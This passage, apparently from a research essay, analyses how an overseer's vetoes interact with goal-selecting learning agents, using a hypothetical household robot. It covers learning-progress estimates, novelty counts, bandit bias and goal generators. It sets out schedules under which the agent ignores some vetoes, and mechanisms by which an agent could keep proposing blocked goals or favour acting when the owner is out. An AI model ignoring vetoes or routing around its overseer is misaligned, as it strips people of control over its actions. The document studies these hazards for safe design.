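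It is hard to say how much x should include. The robot can only estimate its competence, and the estimate depends on how many attempts it has made and how long ago, so x would need a record of recent attempts. If the goals share a network, practice with plates may change how well the robot handles folders. If we kept adding such information, x would eventually include every weight in the network and everything in the replay buffer, and the robot would never be in the same x twice.

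El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with groups of agents. The main results for single learners assume that the future depends only on the current state, and this assumption fails when several learners adapt to one another. The selector and the goal-conditioned policy are two such learners inside one robot. The selector's rewards change as the policy improves, and its choices determine which goals the policy is trained on.

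Many goal selectors based on learning progress use bandit algorithms, which are simpler than Q-learning because they keep a running estimate of the reward from each option and ignore the value of the next state. Their update target is just the observed progress, so the distinction between Q-learning and Sarsa disappears. The robot still has to record that progress under the goal it executed, just as it has to store the executed action after an interruption. If it proposes the desk, goes to the dishwasher after a veto, improves by 0.10 there and records the gain under "desk", the veto affects its estimate for the desk.

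A selector may also carry a memory from one choice to the next. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* found that overrides can do harm through memory. In simulated flights, a drone's policy kept an internal summary of what it had observed, which continued to change while a supervisor flew the manoeuvres. When the policy took over again, the summary held less usable information about the task and the risk of collision was higher. Three redesigned networks receive information about the interruption. The best of them had 74 per cent fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard network and performed no worse without interruptions. The harm occurs after a policy already in use regains control, so a neutral learning rule would not prevent it. A selector that remembers its recent goals could be affected in the same way, though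 nobody seems to have tested this.

### A guarantee for the long run

The 2016 definition allows any bias that eventually fades, which is reasonable for a robot that does one job for years. It suits a curriculum less well, because the agent passes through a curriculum in stages. Colas and colleagues point out that an agent may have too many possible goals to master in its lifetime, and may be able to reach some only after learning more basic skills.

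Suppose the robot cannot learn to file papers until it can clear a desk, and that each skill takes 100 attempts. It proposes clearing the desk three times a day. Without vetoes, it learns to do so in about five weeks and moves on to filing. If the owner instead vetoes every proposal, with θ = 1 − 1/√n on the nth veto, about 2√n attempts get through in the first n proposals. The robot then needs roughly 2,500 proposals to make 100 attempts, which takes more than two years. If she replaces the robot after two years, it will have learned neither skill, even though the 2016 theorem allows this schedule for θ.

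Theorem 14 also assumes that the agent can return to every state. This assumption is hard to satisfy if x includes competence, because a robot that has learned to clear a desk does not normally lose that ability. It passes through each level of competence once or a few times, but the proof requires it to try every goal at every level infinitely often.

An early bias need not be permanent. A selector that always picks some goals at random will eventually return to the desk, and one that follows learning progress will favour the desk again once practice there begins to improve performance. The delay becomes a permanent loss if the robot stops working or exploring before then, or if the goal can be learned only for a limited period.

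### The price of coverage

The 2016 proof obtains coverage by having the agent ignore some interruptions. For goals, this means the robot sometimes clears the desk even though the owner said no. How often that happens depends on the schedule for θ. The table gives the expected number of vetoes the robot ignores, assuming that it keeps proposing the desk in the same selector state and that the owner vetoes it every time.

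| Vetoes issued | Ignored if θ = 1 − 1/√n | Ignored if θ = 1 − 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 19 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 199 | 10 |

The first schedule is the visit-based one from the 2016 paper, with its constant c′ set to 1. About 200 of the first 10,000 vetoes fail, or 2 per cent, but the failure rate is much higher at the start. The robot always ignores the first veto, because θ is 0 when n is 1, and it ignores about half of the first ten. Since n counts visits to a single state, this happens again in every new state. Setting c′ to 0.1 cuts the total to about 20 and the chance of ignoring the first veto to 10 per cent.

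The time-based schedule is worse. If its constant is also 1 and the owner issues a veto at every step, the robot would ignore about 79,000 vetoes in the first million steps, and would still be ignoring about 7 per cent of them at the end. The rate falls to 1 per cent only when t reaches e^100, a number with 44 digits.

Goal selectors may allow a faster schedule even when the owner vetoes every proposal. The 2016 schedules are slow because the exploration rate has to shrink along with 1 − θ, but a goal selector can keep exploring. If the robot always proposes the desk with at least some fixed probability, then 1 − θ can shrink as fast as 1/n and the robot will still attempt the desk infinitely often. The last column of the table shows this case, in which the robot ignores only 10 vetoes out of 10,000.

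But the robot then has only ten attempts at the desk to learn from. It would need more than 10^43 vetoes to make 100 attempts under this schedule. With early vetoes and a fallback that is never the desk, the robot attempts a goal the owner always vetoes only when a veto fails. If clearing a desk takes 100 attempts to learn, she must put up with 100 unwanted attempts, and the schedule determines only when they happen. The only way to reduce the number is to get the experience elsewhere, such as from a simulator or the data from other goals.

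Whether an overseer could accept this depends on how much harm one attempt can do. Ignoring a veto on the dishwasher wastes some water, and ignoring one on the desk muddles the owner's papers. If a goal could injure someone, the overseer could not accept even one ignored veto.

Current guidance for AI agents leaves little room for ignoring vetoes. A companion report included in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists interruptibility among ten principles for managing agents and describes frameworks that place the power to stop an agent in hard-coded system privileges, outside the agent's reasoning loop. The 2016 scheme, by contrast, explicitly makes θ part of the agent.

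The timing also conflicts with the companion report, which favours graduated autonomy, in which people relax their approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A rising θ gives the overseer the least control at the start, when the robot is least competent. She also has to veto consistently thousands of times, while the companion report warns of approval fatigue, where people who see too many requests start to approve them without looking. An owner who sees half of her first ten vetoes fail may also conclude that the button is broken.

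As a compromise, an overseer could tolerate some ignored vetoes for goals whose effects people can reverse, and insist on strict vetoes everywhere else. The companion report describes proposals for "undo" and rollback mechanisms that would make such reversals possible. The overseer could also let the robot practise on an empty desk. Either arrangement provides coverage for only some combinations of goal and situation.

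If she insists on a strict veto, the theorem's coverage premise fails at the selector level. When the fallback is never the desk, the veto operator gives the desk zero probability of being executed on every visit, so the selector's estimate for it stays at the designer's initial value and reflects nothing the robot has learned about desks. If that value is 0.5 and the dishwasher yields 0.10, a selector that favours the highest estimate will keep proposing the desk forever. If it is 0, the selector will propose the desk only through random exploration.

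The error can spread if the selector is a Q-learner. Its target for the dishwasher includes the value of the best goal available afterwards, which may be the untested estimate of 0.5 for the desk. A designer could leave vetoed goals out when choosing that best goal, but the selector would then learn values for a world in which the desk is forbidden, so it would not be indifferent to the veto.

### The policy and the selector compared

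There is a stronger case for carrying the 2016 results over to the goal-conditioned policy than to the selector. One can treat the pair (s,g) as the policy's state, with g fixed while the agent pursues that goal. The Q-learning target is then r + γ max Q(s′,·,g), where r is the reward for goal g. Given the state, the goal and the executed action, the target does not depend on v, θ or f. An early veto only changes which goal the robot starts with, and Q-learning converges to the same values wherever the agent starts, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. The guarantee should therefore hold for every goal the robot still pursues often enough. The robot may even learn faster how to load the dishwasher, since it now pursues that goal 88 per cent of the time instead of 25.

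After a late veto, the robot should record that the attempt has ended but the task has not. When the owner stops it at the second folder, the desk still has to be cleared. If the robot records that moment as the end of the task, the learning target includes only the immediate reward and omits everything that would have followed.

The argument also assumes that the scoring functions stay fixed. Colas and colleagues describe agents that learn their goal representations and scoring functions from experience. In such an agent, vetoes could gradually change which situations count as a cleared desk, and the policy's rewards would then depend on the vetoes.

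| Assumption in the 2016 proof | Goal-conditioned policy | Goal selector |
|---|---|---|
| The override depends only on the history | Holds | Fails, though the more general theorem covers it |
| Reward and next state depend only on the current state and choice | Holds if scoring functions are fixed | Holds only if x includes competence |
| The agent keeps trying every choice in every state | Can hold for goals the robot still pursues | Fails under a strict veto, and is unrealistic if x includes competence |

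The selector comes closest to meeting these assumptions when the robot's skills no longer change. Some hierarchical agents train the lower-level policies separately from the high-level one. If a designer trains the lower-level policies first, freezes them and gives the selector an external reward, each goal becomes an option with stable results. The selector's problem is then close to ordinary Q-learning, with the discount adjusted for how long each pursuit lasts, though θ must still be below 1 for any goal the owner always vetoes. But a robot with frozen skills makes no learning progress, so this arrangement is useless for an agent that chooses goals in order to improve.

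## Learning-progress estimates: how a missing or failed attempt changes what the agent wants to practise

A selector that chooses goals by learning progress relies on estimates of the agent's competence, which come from a record of past attempts. A veto leaves a missing or unfinished attempt in that record, and the designer has to decide how to record it. Under one plausible rule, a series of vetoes makes the household robot propose the desk less often, then more often than ever before, and then hardly at all.

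### Three ways to estimate progress

Ideally, the selector would know how much the agent's competence on a goal will rise if it practises that goal next. If C_t(g) is the competence on goal g after t episodes, where an episode is one attempt at one goal, the gain from k more episodes is

C_{t+k}(g) − C_t(g).

Nobody can observe this in advance, so most systems assume the near future will resemble the recent past and use C_t(g) − C_{t−k}(g) instead, often as an absolute value (ALP). *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of estimating the two terms.

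An online estimate uses only the attempts that the agent makes anyway. For each goal, the agent keeps its last 2M outcomes, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and computes

ALP(g) = |average of the newest M outcomes − average of the oldest M outcomes|.

The experiments used buffers of 100 outcomes, so M was 50. The estimate requires nothing extra, but it changes only when the agent attempts that goal. If loading the dishwasher also makes the robot better at handling folders, its record for the desk won't reflect that improvement.

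An evaluation-based estimate does detect such transfer. Training stops at regular intervals so that the agent can take a test on every goal, and the difference in results between two rounds gives the ALP. This requires a lot of testing. Even after pooling the goals into a few groups, Gaven and colleagues ran 2,048 tests per group for every 1,000 training episodes, and they judged it impractical to test thousands of goals individually.

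The paper's own method, MAGELLAN, trains a predictor of competence. A language model takes the goal and a description of the starting scene as input, and a small network on top of it outputs a probability of success. The predictor learns from the outcomes of the last 5,000 episodes. The system saves a copy of the predictor at each update and keeps the last 100. It estimates absolute learning progress (ALP) on a goal as the absolute difference between the newest and oldest copies' predictions. The selector picks a share of goals at random, which falls from 100 to 20 per cent during training, and draws the rest in proportion to ALP.

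Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where an agent picks up objects, waters seeds, feeds the grown plants to young herbivores and feeds the herbivores to young carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, so growing a lion is impossible if the scene contains no water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80 per cent were impossible and only 0.1 per cent involved carnivores. After 500,000 episodes, the agent that used MAGELLAN succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every category of possible goals. Agents that kept a separate buffer for each goal, or chose goals at random, did not reach this level. An agent with one buffer per group of goals learned faster than the MAGELLAN agent, but an expert had to define the groups and separate out the impossible goals.

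Some of the same researchers reused MAGELLAN as the goal sampler in a larger system, *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025). Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) question the assumption that past progress predicts future progress in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They point out that records of past progress can be out of date and cannot rank goals on which the agent has never made any. Vetoes make both problems worse because they stop the agent from collecting new outcomes.

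### Four ways to record a veto

None of these papers includes an overseer who rejects goals. The results below come from applying their formulas to the household robot, with invented numbers.

Let M be 10. The robot succeeded in 2 of the oldest 10 attempts at the desk in its buffer and in 6 of the newest 10, so competence has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 and the ALP is 0.4. The other three goals each have an ALP of 0.05, and the robot picks a fifth of its goals at random. So it proposes the desk with probability 0.8 × 0.4/0.55 + 0.2/4, or about 63 per cent. From now on, the owner vetoes the desk every time.

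The simplest rule is to record nothing when the owner vetoes a goal. The desk's buffer then stops changing, its ALP stays at 0.4, and the robot proposes the desk 63 per cent of the time while the owner keeps refusing. A twin without vetoes would have practised until its competence levelled off. Both halves of its buffer would then have shown the same success rate, and it would have proposed the desk only 5 per cent of the time, through random choice. The robot ends up favouring the vetoed goal, even though every update is neutral, because the strict veto has removed coverage of the desk.

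This result depends on counting the window in attempts, whereas MAGELLAN's saved copies cover a stretch of training time. Once all the copies date from after the last attempt at the desk, the oldest and newest have been trained on much the same evidence about it, so their predictions tend to agree and the ALP drifts towards zero. The robot then stops proposing the desk. Recording nothing can therefore steer the robot towards vetoed goals or away from them, depending on how the window is measured, which a designer might never connect with oversight.

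A designer might instead record each veto as a failure because the desk was not cleared. Each new failure pushes the oldest outcome out of the buffer and moves another outcome from the newer half to the older half. If the successes are spread evenly within each half, the estimates change as follows.

| Vetoes recorded as failures | Older half | Newer half | ALP | Share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
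| 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 51% |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 69% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 58% |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

After four vetoes the robot almost stops proposing the desk, so the vetoes appear to the owner to have worked. But random choice still selects the desk about once in 20 proposals, and the fifth veto makes the two halves of the buffer differ again. After ten vetoes the robot proposes the desk more often than it did before the first veto. After 20, the buffer contains only failures and the desk's share of proposals drops back to 5 per cent. The whole cycle takes about 57 proposals on average, including about 20 between the fourth and fifth vetoes. With M = 50, as in the MAGELLAN experiments, the ALP would reach zero after 20 vetoes, peak after 50 and return to zero only after 100.

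The rebound comes from taking the absolute value, because a run of vetoes looks the same in the buffer as losing a skill. Some selectors instead treat any decline as zero progress. With one of these, the robot would drop the desk after the fourth veto and return to it only by chance.

The false failures also affect the robot's proposals after the owner changes her mind. Suppose she allows the desk again after 20 vetoes, and the robot's competence is still 0.6. After ten real attempts, the newer half shows 0.6 and the older half 0, so the ALP is 0.6 again. The robot then devotes more than two thirds of its proposals to a skill that has not changed.

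A third possibility is to credit the fallback goal's outcome to the proposed goal. Few designers would choose this, but it can easily happen by accident if the software stores each outcome next to the selector's proposal. Say the fallback is fetching a cup, which the robot does successfully 95 per cent of the time. After ten vetoes, the newer half of the desk's buffer shows 0.95 and the older half 0.6. After 20, both show 0.95 and the ALP is zero. The records now list the desk as mastered, although the robot has not touched it since the vetoes began.

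In a system like HERAKLES, this mistake could affect what the agent does as well as what it practises. A language model plans by calling on skills that a smaller network carries out, and an estimate of competence determines which skills the planner may use. If successes at fetching a cup were counted as successes at clearing the desk, the planner could include clearing the desk as a reliable step in a larger job.

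The remaining rule is to ignore the veto and measure competence in separate tests. The estimate is then accurate, but a test of desk-clearing is an attempt to clear the desk, so the owner has to permit it or the robot has to do the test elsewhere. An accurate estimate also doesn't restore the choices the robot would have made without vetoes. Because the robot isn't practising, it scores about 0.6 in every round of tests, so its measured progress is correctly zero and the selector stops choosing desk-clearing.

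### How one veto affects similar goals

When each goal has its own buffer, a veto on the desk does not affect the records for the kitchen table, but a learned predictor does not keep goals separate in this way. Gaven and colleagues designed MAGELLAN so that an outcome on one goal also changes its predictions for goals with a similar meaning, which is why it can handle thousands of goals.

Suppose the robot has a fifth goal, clearing the kitchen table, with a steady competence of 0.6. The owner vetoes the desk several times, and the system records each veto as a failure. The predictor lowers its estimate for the desk from 0.6 to 0.2 and, because the two jobs sound alike, lowers its estimate for the table by half as much, from 0.6 to 0.4. The table now has an ALP of 0.2, although the owner has never vetoed it and the robot is no worse at it. If the other three goals stay at 0.05, the table's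 share of proposals rises from the 4 per cent that random choice provides to 25 per cent. The share falls back to 4 per cent once the oldest saved copy of the predictor also predicts 0.4, unless successes at the table have corrected the prediction by then.

The predictor may also learn what the failures have in common. By the end of training, MAGELLAN's internal representation grouped many impossible goals by the object missing from the scene, such as water. It also placed a few goals involving carnivores among the impossible ones, probably because the agent had not fully mastered them. A goal that always fails because someone vetoes it could also be placed among the impossible goals.

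If vetoes are recorded as failures and the scene description includes whether the owner is at home, her presence could affect the predictor's estimates in the same way as missing water. The predictor would learn that clearing the desk fails when she is in and succeeds when she is out. HERAKLES estimates competence separately for each situation and mostly offers the planner skills that it expects to work there. A filter like this would offer desk-clearing mainly when she is out, even if no part of the system represented avoiding her.

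Carta and colleagues address a simpler version of this problem, in which a skill with a low score gets no practice and so keeps its low score. They make each skill available with probability max(C, ε), where C is the agent's estimated competence at that skill in the current situation and ε is a small constant, so the planner sometimes gets the chance to try a neglected skill. This floor can't break the cycle under a strict veto, because the owner blocks those attempts too.

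Generalisation also helps if the system records nothing for a veto, because the robot's practice at the kitchen table keeps its estimate for the desk up to date. A separate buffer for the desk could not do this. Gaven and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation on goals that the agent had not trained on. MAGELLAN's predictions were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate buffers, which start every new goal at zero. MAGELLAN's error was only 0.01 for picking up objects but 0.30 for growing carnivores. All of these goals belonged to categories that the agent had practised, so a vetoed goal that resembles nothing else the robot does would benefit much less.

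### When vetoes depend on results

The owner in these examples vetoes the desk regardless of how an attempt goes. A real owner is more likely to object after watching an attempt go wrong, and her vetoes then determine which outcomes enter the average.

Statisticians have studied this problem in bandits, where someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proved that if good results make an option more likely to be chosen again, its recorded average tends to be too low. The proof also assumes that one option's results do not affect the choice among the others. An option that starts with bad luck gets few further tries, so its average stays low, while later results correct the average of an option that starts with good luck. The bias disappears only if the number of tries does not depend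 on the option's own results.

In the paper's smallest example, an experimenter tries two options once each, then gives a third try to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. If each option has a 50% chance of success, the first option's recorded success rate averages 0.44 instead of 0.50.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, derived a formula that holds for any rule of choosing:

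bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / E[number of tries].

Here Cov is the covariance, which is positive if high averages tend to go with many tries, and E is the expected value. Suppose the robot clears the desk half the time. The owner watches its first attempt, permanently vetoes the desk if it fails, and otherwise allows one more attempt. The record is equally likely to contain a single failure, with an average of 0, or a success and one further attempt, with an expected average of 0.75. The overall expected average is 0.375, so on average the record understates the robot's competence by 0.125, which matches the formula.

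The bias can also go the other way. If practice stops at the first success, for instance because the owner decides the robot has shown it can do the job, the record always ends with a success. Shin and colleagues' formula for this case gives an expected average of 0.69 when the true success rate is 0.50.

Choosing goals for their high scores has a related effect. If competence at a goal is fixed at 0.5, luck alone will produce an average ALP of about 0.18 with M = 10, and about 0.08 with M = 50. A selector that follows ALP proposes goals most often when luck has inflated their scores, so many vetoes will fall on goals with inflated scores. If the system records nothing after a veto, the score stays inflated, whereas in the unvetoed twin the next few attempts would have brought it down.

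These theorems apply only partly to a learning robot. They assume that each option has a fixed average, but practice raises competence. They also use all past results, whereas the robot's buffer discards old ones. An ALP selector also breaks the main condition in Nie and colleagues' theorem, because a success can shrink the measured change and make the goal less likely to be selected again. The covariance formula is still a reason to check whether the number of attempts depends on their results.

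Such biases can vanish as data accumulate, and *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) gives conditions under which the average converges to the true value. But convergence can be slow. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) analyses UCB1, a standard method that favours options with high averages or few tries. For any option that is not the single best, the bias relative to the standard error shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the total number of choices. Going from a thousand choices to a million therefore reduces it by only 29 per cent. Under a strict veto, no data accumulate for the vetoed goal, so its average cannot converge.

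### Possible repairs

If the owner objects to the desk because of her papers, the robot could be tested in a simulated study. Testing the goal would then not conflict with vetoing it, but a robot that is only tested there makes no progress, so the selector will still drop the desk.

A better measure would estimate future progress directly. The designer could let a copy of the robot practise in the simulator for k episodes, record the gain, and discard the copy. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration (2026)* suggests a related score for future work. The agent would adapt to a goal before each test, and the score would measure how much its performance after adaptation had changed since an earlier point in training.

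But a correct estimate of future progress would make the selector keep proposing the desk despite vetoes. If practice could raise the robot's competence from 0.6 to 0.7, that remains true however often the owner refuses. The robot drops the desk if it accurately measures past progress and keeps proposing it if it accurately measures future progress, whereas its unvetoed twin practises until it has learned the skill. To match the twin, the robot would have to keep what it learns in the simulator, and the simulated desk would have to be realistic enough for the skill to carry over.

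It is easier to mark the desk's estimate as stale by storing the date of the last real attempt and why there have been none since. The selector could then halve the ALP after every 100 episodes without a new outcome. In the example, the desk's share of proposals would fall from 63 per cent to 51, then 37, then 25. This spares the owner some repeated requests, but it also builds in a tendency to avoid vetoes. The stored reason is probably more useful than the decay, because it lets the designer distinguish a goal the robot has finished learning from one the owner has blocked, and restore the old estimate if the owner lifts the veto.

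Statisticians often correct for uneven sampling with inverse-probability weighting, which weights each outcome by one over the probability of observing it. The robot can do this because it makes its own random draws. It has the probability that it would propose the desk, a record of whether the owner objected, and the probability θ that it would then comply, so it doesn't need a model of her habits. If it proposes the desk with probability 0.63 and she always objects, the weights are as follows.

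| Compliance probability θ | Probability of attempting the desk | Weight of each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.063 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 0.0063 | 158 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined |

At θ = 0.99, a thousand choices yield about six attempts, and a single lucky success counts 158 times. At θ = 1, the method fails. Wang and colleagues note that such corrections require every option to have a positive probability at every step, which also rules them out for deterministic methods like UCB1. Weighting could correct a record of outcomes that depends on the vetoes, but only if the robot sometimes ignores a veto, and it can't replace the competence the robot would have gained from the missed practice.

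One can also try to infer progress without any attempts. Before training starts, Pappalardo and colleagues ask a language model which other skills would indicate that an agent is ready to practise a given goal. The feasibility of goal m is then

f(m) = E(⊥,m) + Σ E(s,m) P(s),

where P(s) is the agent's current competence at skill s, E(s,m) is the weight of that skill as evidence, and E(⊥,m) is the weight given to the possibility that the agent can learn m from scratch. The weights add up to 1. If clearing the kitchen table has a weight of 0.7 and fetching a cup 0.3, and the robot's competence at them is 0.6 and 0.95, the feasibility of the desk is about 0.71. A veto on the desk does not appear anywhere in this calculation, though it can still affect the result by changing how much the robot practises the other skills.

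The method also adds a score for how much each goal would help with others. Pappalardo and colleagues tested both additions on 256 goals in Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. When the target was placing a furnace, the full method succeeded 79 per cent of the time after about 1.5 billion steps, compared with 0 per cent for ALP alone. Most of the improvement came from the score for helping with other goals. With feasibility added, the agent learned some targets earlier but the furnace later, so the evidence for feasibility, the addition most relevant here, is weak.

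The two additions could also cause problems when vetoes are recorded as failures. The method uses feasibility only for goals at which the agent performs poorly. After 20 false failures, the desk would appear to be one of those goals and the robot would appear ready to learn it, so the selector would start proposing it again. The desk would also never count as solved, so skills that lead up to it would keep their extra priority, and the robot would go on preparing for a goal it isn't allowed to pursue.

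People seem to track progress that has not yet shown up in their results. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, asked 175 participants in a 2024 study to play alchemists. Over 144 rounds, each participant chose a potion and tried to find the right sequence of ingredients. The success rate for a potion stays at zero until the first success, so ordinary learning progress is zero too. But each wrong sequence rules out one possibility, as when someone works through the combinations of a lock. The researchers defined latent learning progress as

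1 − (sequences tried) / (possible sequences),

and set it to 0 once the participant found the recipe. Despite its name, the number measures how much remains to be searched. Models that included it explained the participants' choices better than models based on ordinary learning progress, although people differed in how they used it.

An early veto does not affect this number, because the agent has tried no new sequence. A late veto can make it badly wrong if the agent records the interrupted attempt as a failure. Suppose a potion has 12 possible sequences and an overseer interrupts the agent halfway through the correct one. The agent rules out that sequence, tries the other 11 without success and calculates 1 − 12/12 = 0, the same value as for a solved potion. To avoid this error, it would have to record the interrupted sequence as untested. The measure also requires a short list of possible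 solutions and feedback that is always correct, as in the potion game. Clearing a desk has neither, so the household robot would need some other model of what it has left to learn.

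## Goal-sampling statistics and goal generators: how counts, novelty scores and prompts record vetoes

A goal selector can be guided by statistics other than learning progress, such as how often the agent has tried a goal, how rare an outcome is, or how hard a goal seems. Some agents also build their own list of goals as they explore. As before, the effects of vetoes come from applying published rules to the household robot, with invented numbers.

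### Counting attempts or counting proposals

The simplest statistic is a counter for each goal. If the robot has tried a goal n times, the selector gives that goal a novelty bonus, such as 1/√n, and it draws goals in proportion to their bonuses.

Suppose the robot has ten goals and has tried each of them once when its owner starts vetoing the desk. After each veto, the selector draws again until it proposes a goal she allows. Once the robot has tried the other nine goals 100 times each, their bonuses are 0.1 each, or 0.9 in total, while the desk's is still 1. The desk therefore makes up about 53 per cent of proposals (1/1.9). By then the owner has vetoed it about 660 times. If she keeps vetoing it until the other goals reach 10,000 attempts each, the desk's share rises to 92 per cent.

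This counter goes up when the robot executes a goal. A designer could count proposals instead, so that each veto lowers the desk's bonus. The table compares a robot using each method with a twin that has no vetoes, after each robot has completed 901 tasks.

| | Desk's count | Count of each other goal | Desk's share of proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetoes | 90 | 90 | 10% |
| Vetoes, counting executed goals | 1 | 100 | 53% |
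| Vetoes, counting proposed goals | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Neither method reproduces the twin's counts. Counting proposals comes closer, and it would match them on average if each veto used up the robot's turn instead of leading to another draw. But the twin has attempted the desk 90 times, and the robot only once. If the owner lifts the veto, a selector that counts proposals will treat the desk as thoroughly explored. The designer could avoid this by keeping both counts, using proposals to choose goals and attempts to record what the robot has practised.

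Neutrality and indifference do not coincide here, just as they did not when the robot recorded nothing after a veto. Counting executed goals is neutral but biases the robot's proposals. If the robot counts proposed goals instead, it proposes the desk as often as the twin does, but the counting is not neutral, because the desk's count may also have risen when the robot loads the dishwasher, and the chance of that depends on θ.

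Ignoring some vetoes limits the inflation but doesn't remove it. If θ is 0.9 and the selector counts executed goals, the desk's count settles at (1 − θ)^(2/3), or about 22 per cent, of each other goal's count. The desk then makes up 19 per cent of proposals, compared with 34 per cent when θ is 0.99.

Some real selectors mix the two methods. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes Go-Explore, a family of algorithms that keep an archive of situations they have reached, grouped into cells. The algorithm picks a cell, returns to it and explores from there. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) uses a visit weight of 1/√(visits + 1) and counts a visit both when the algorithm selects a cell and when the agent comes close to one. *TopoExplore* (2026) describes the standard selection rule as using three counts: how often the algorithm has chosen a cell, how often it has seen that cell, and how often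 it has chosen that cell since finding a new one. If an overseer vetoed one cell 100 times after the algorithm had chosen it, the first count would make the cell look familiar, the second unfamiliar and the third unproductive. The net effect would depend on how the designer weighted the three counts.

### Rare outcomes and difficult goals

When goals are images or positions, no two outcomes are exactly alike, so counting them helps little. Colas and colleagues describe selectors that instead train a density model, which estimates how common each kind of outcome is in the agent's experience. Some aim for even coverage of all goals, while others favour rare outcomes more strongly.

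This choice makes a large difference under a veto. Suppose the robot's records contain one cleared desk and 100 outcomes for each of the other nine goals, and the selector picks its next goal from these records. If it divides each outcome's chance by the estimated frequency of that kind of outcome, all ten goals are equally likely, so the desk has a 10 per cent chance, the same as in the twin. If it divides by the square of the frequency, the desk's chance rises to 92 per cent.

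A density model can also confuse similar outcomes. A cleared kitchen table looks much like a cleared desk, so practice at the table can make a cleared desk seem less rare. Late vetoes add many images of a desk with two folders moved. If the model learns from everything the robot sees, it will also count the times the owner clears the desk herself.

Measures of difficulty fail in other ways. In some systems that Colas and colleagues review, a second policy proposes the goals and earns a reward when they are neither too easy nor impossible. If such a system scored each veto as a failed attempt, a goal that the owner always vetoed would look impossible, and the policy would learn to avoid it. An easy goal that she vetoed half the time would look moderately hard, so the policy would favour it, as with the interrupted cup trips.

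Another method trains several value functions and selects goals for which their estimates differ. The estimates are similar when the agent always succeeds or always fails. But they may also differ because the value functions have little data on a goal, so a vetoed goal could keep a high score even if it is easy.

In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to arrange five blocks. For each step from one arrangement to another, the agent keeps a success rate that starts at 0.5, and each new outcome makes up 1 per cent of the updated rate. If the system recorded vetoes as failures, 69 of them would halve the rate. When tested, the agent chooses the route with the highest product of success rates, so it would tend to avoid routes that include the vetoed step. The system also pools results across arrangements that differ only in which block is where,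 which makes the samples 120 times larger. A veto on one arrangement would therefore count against all equivalent arrangements.

### Goals the overseer never saw

Some agents start with an empty list of goals and add to it as they act. *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (Akakzia and Sigaud, 2022) describes one such agent, which uses a similar arm with five blocks that have about 75,000 physically reachable arrangements. After each attempt, the algorithm adds the final arrangement to the list if it is new, and it draws later goals uniformly from the list. Vetoing a listed goal would not raise its share of proposals, because the selector has no counts or scores to distort.

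A late veto could still add a goal to the list. The algorithm adds whatever arrangement the attempt ended in, so if an overseer stopped an attempt halfway, the unfinished arrangement would become a goal. The household robot could then acquire the goal of having two folders moved and the rest of the desk untouched.

When an agent discovers new goals by achieving earlier ones, vetoing an early goal can keep later goals off its list. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied such an agent in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, where it learns to freeze and boil water in a text-based kitchen. The agent needs water before it can make ice or steam, so an overseer who vetoed the goal of turning on the tap for fear of flooding might also prevent it from discovering ice or steam.

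Suppose each goal the household robot achieves leads it to three new ones. Vetoing one goal then removes 3, 9 and 27 goals at the next three levels, a total of 39 besides the one the owner rejected. The owner's log records only one veto, and she never gets to decide about the other 39 goals. This calculation assumes only one route to each goal. In general, a veto removes a later goal only if every route to it passes through the vetoed one, so the losses should be greatest early on, when the robot knows few routes.

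Some evidence suggests that small changes in which goals an agent pursues can greatly change what it discovers. In experiments by Akakzia and colleagues, a simulated partner sometimes suggested a goal at the edge of what the agent knew and then one just beyond it. A few such suggestions were enough for the agent to master stacks of five blocks, which it had not managed alone. Nobody seems to have run the reverse experiment of blocking a few goals and recording what the agent never finds.

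Suggestions like these could also repair the loss, since the owner could name the goals her veto had made unreachable. The simulated partner had a map of every possible arrangement, but the owner has no such map of her house.

### Generators that absorb the filter

A trained generator produces new goals that resemble its training examples. Colas and colleagues note that nearly all the selection methods they review stay within the range of known outcomes, often because a generative model has learned that range from past experience. If the generator is trained only on goals the agent pursued, it also learns which goals the overseer lets through.

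Let p_k(g) be the probability that the generator produces goal g after k rounds of retraining, and let a(g) = 1 − θv(g) be the chance that the goal survives oversight. If each round fits the generator perfectly to the accepted goals from the previous round, then

p_{k+1}(g) = p_k(g) a(g) / Σ p_k(g′) a(g′),

where the sum runs over all goals g′. Suppose the desk starts at 10 per cent and the owner vetoes half of the desk proposals, with θ = 1. Its share falls to 5.3 per cent after one round, 2.7 after two and 1.4 after three. After ten rounds, it is about one in 9,000. An owner who objects only half the time has in effect banned the goal. If she then stops objecting, a(g) becomes 1 for every goal and the desk's share stays where it is. With a strict veto on every desk proposal, the goal disappears after the first round.

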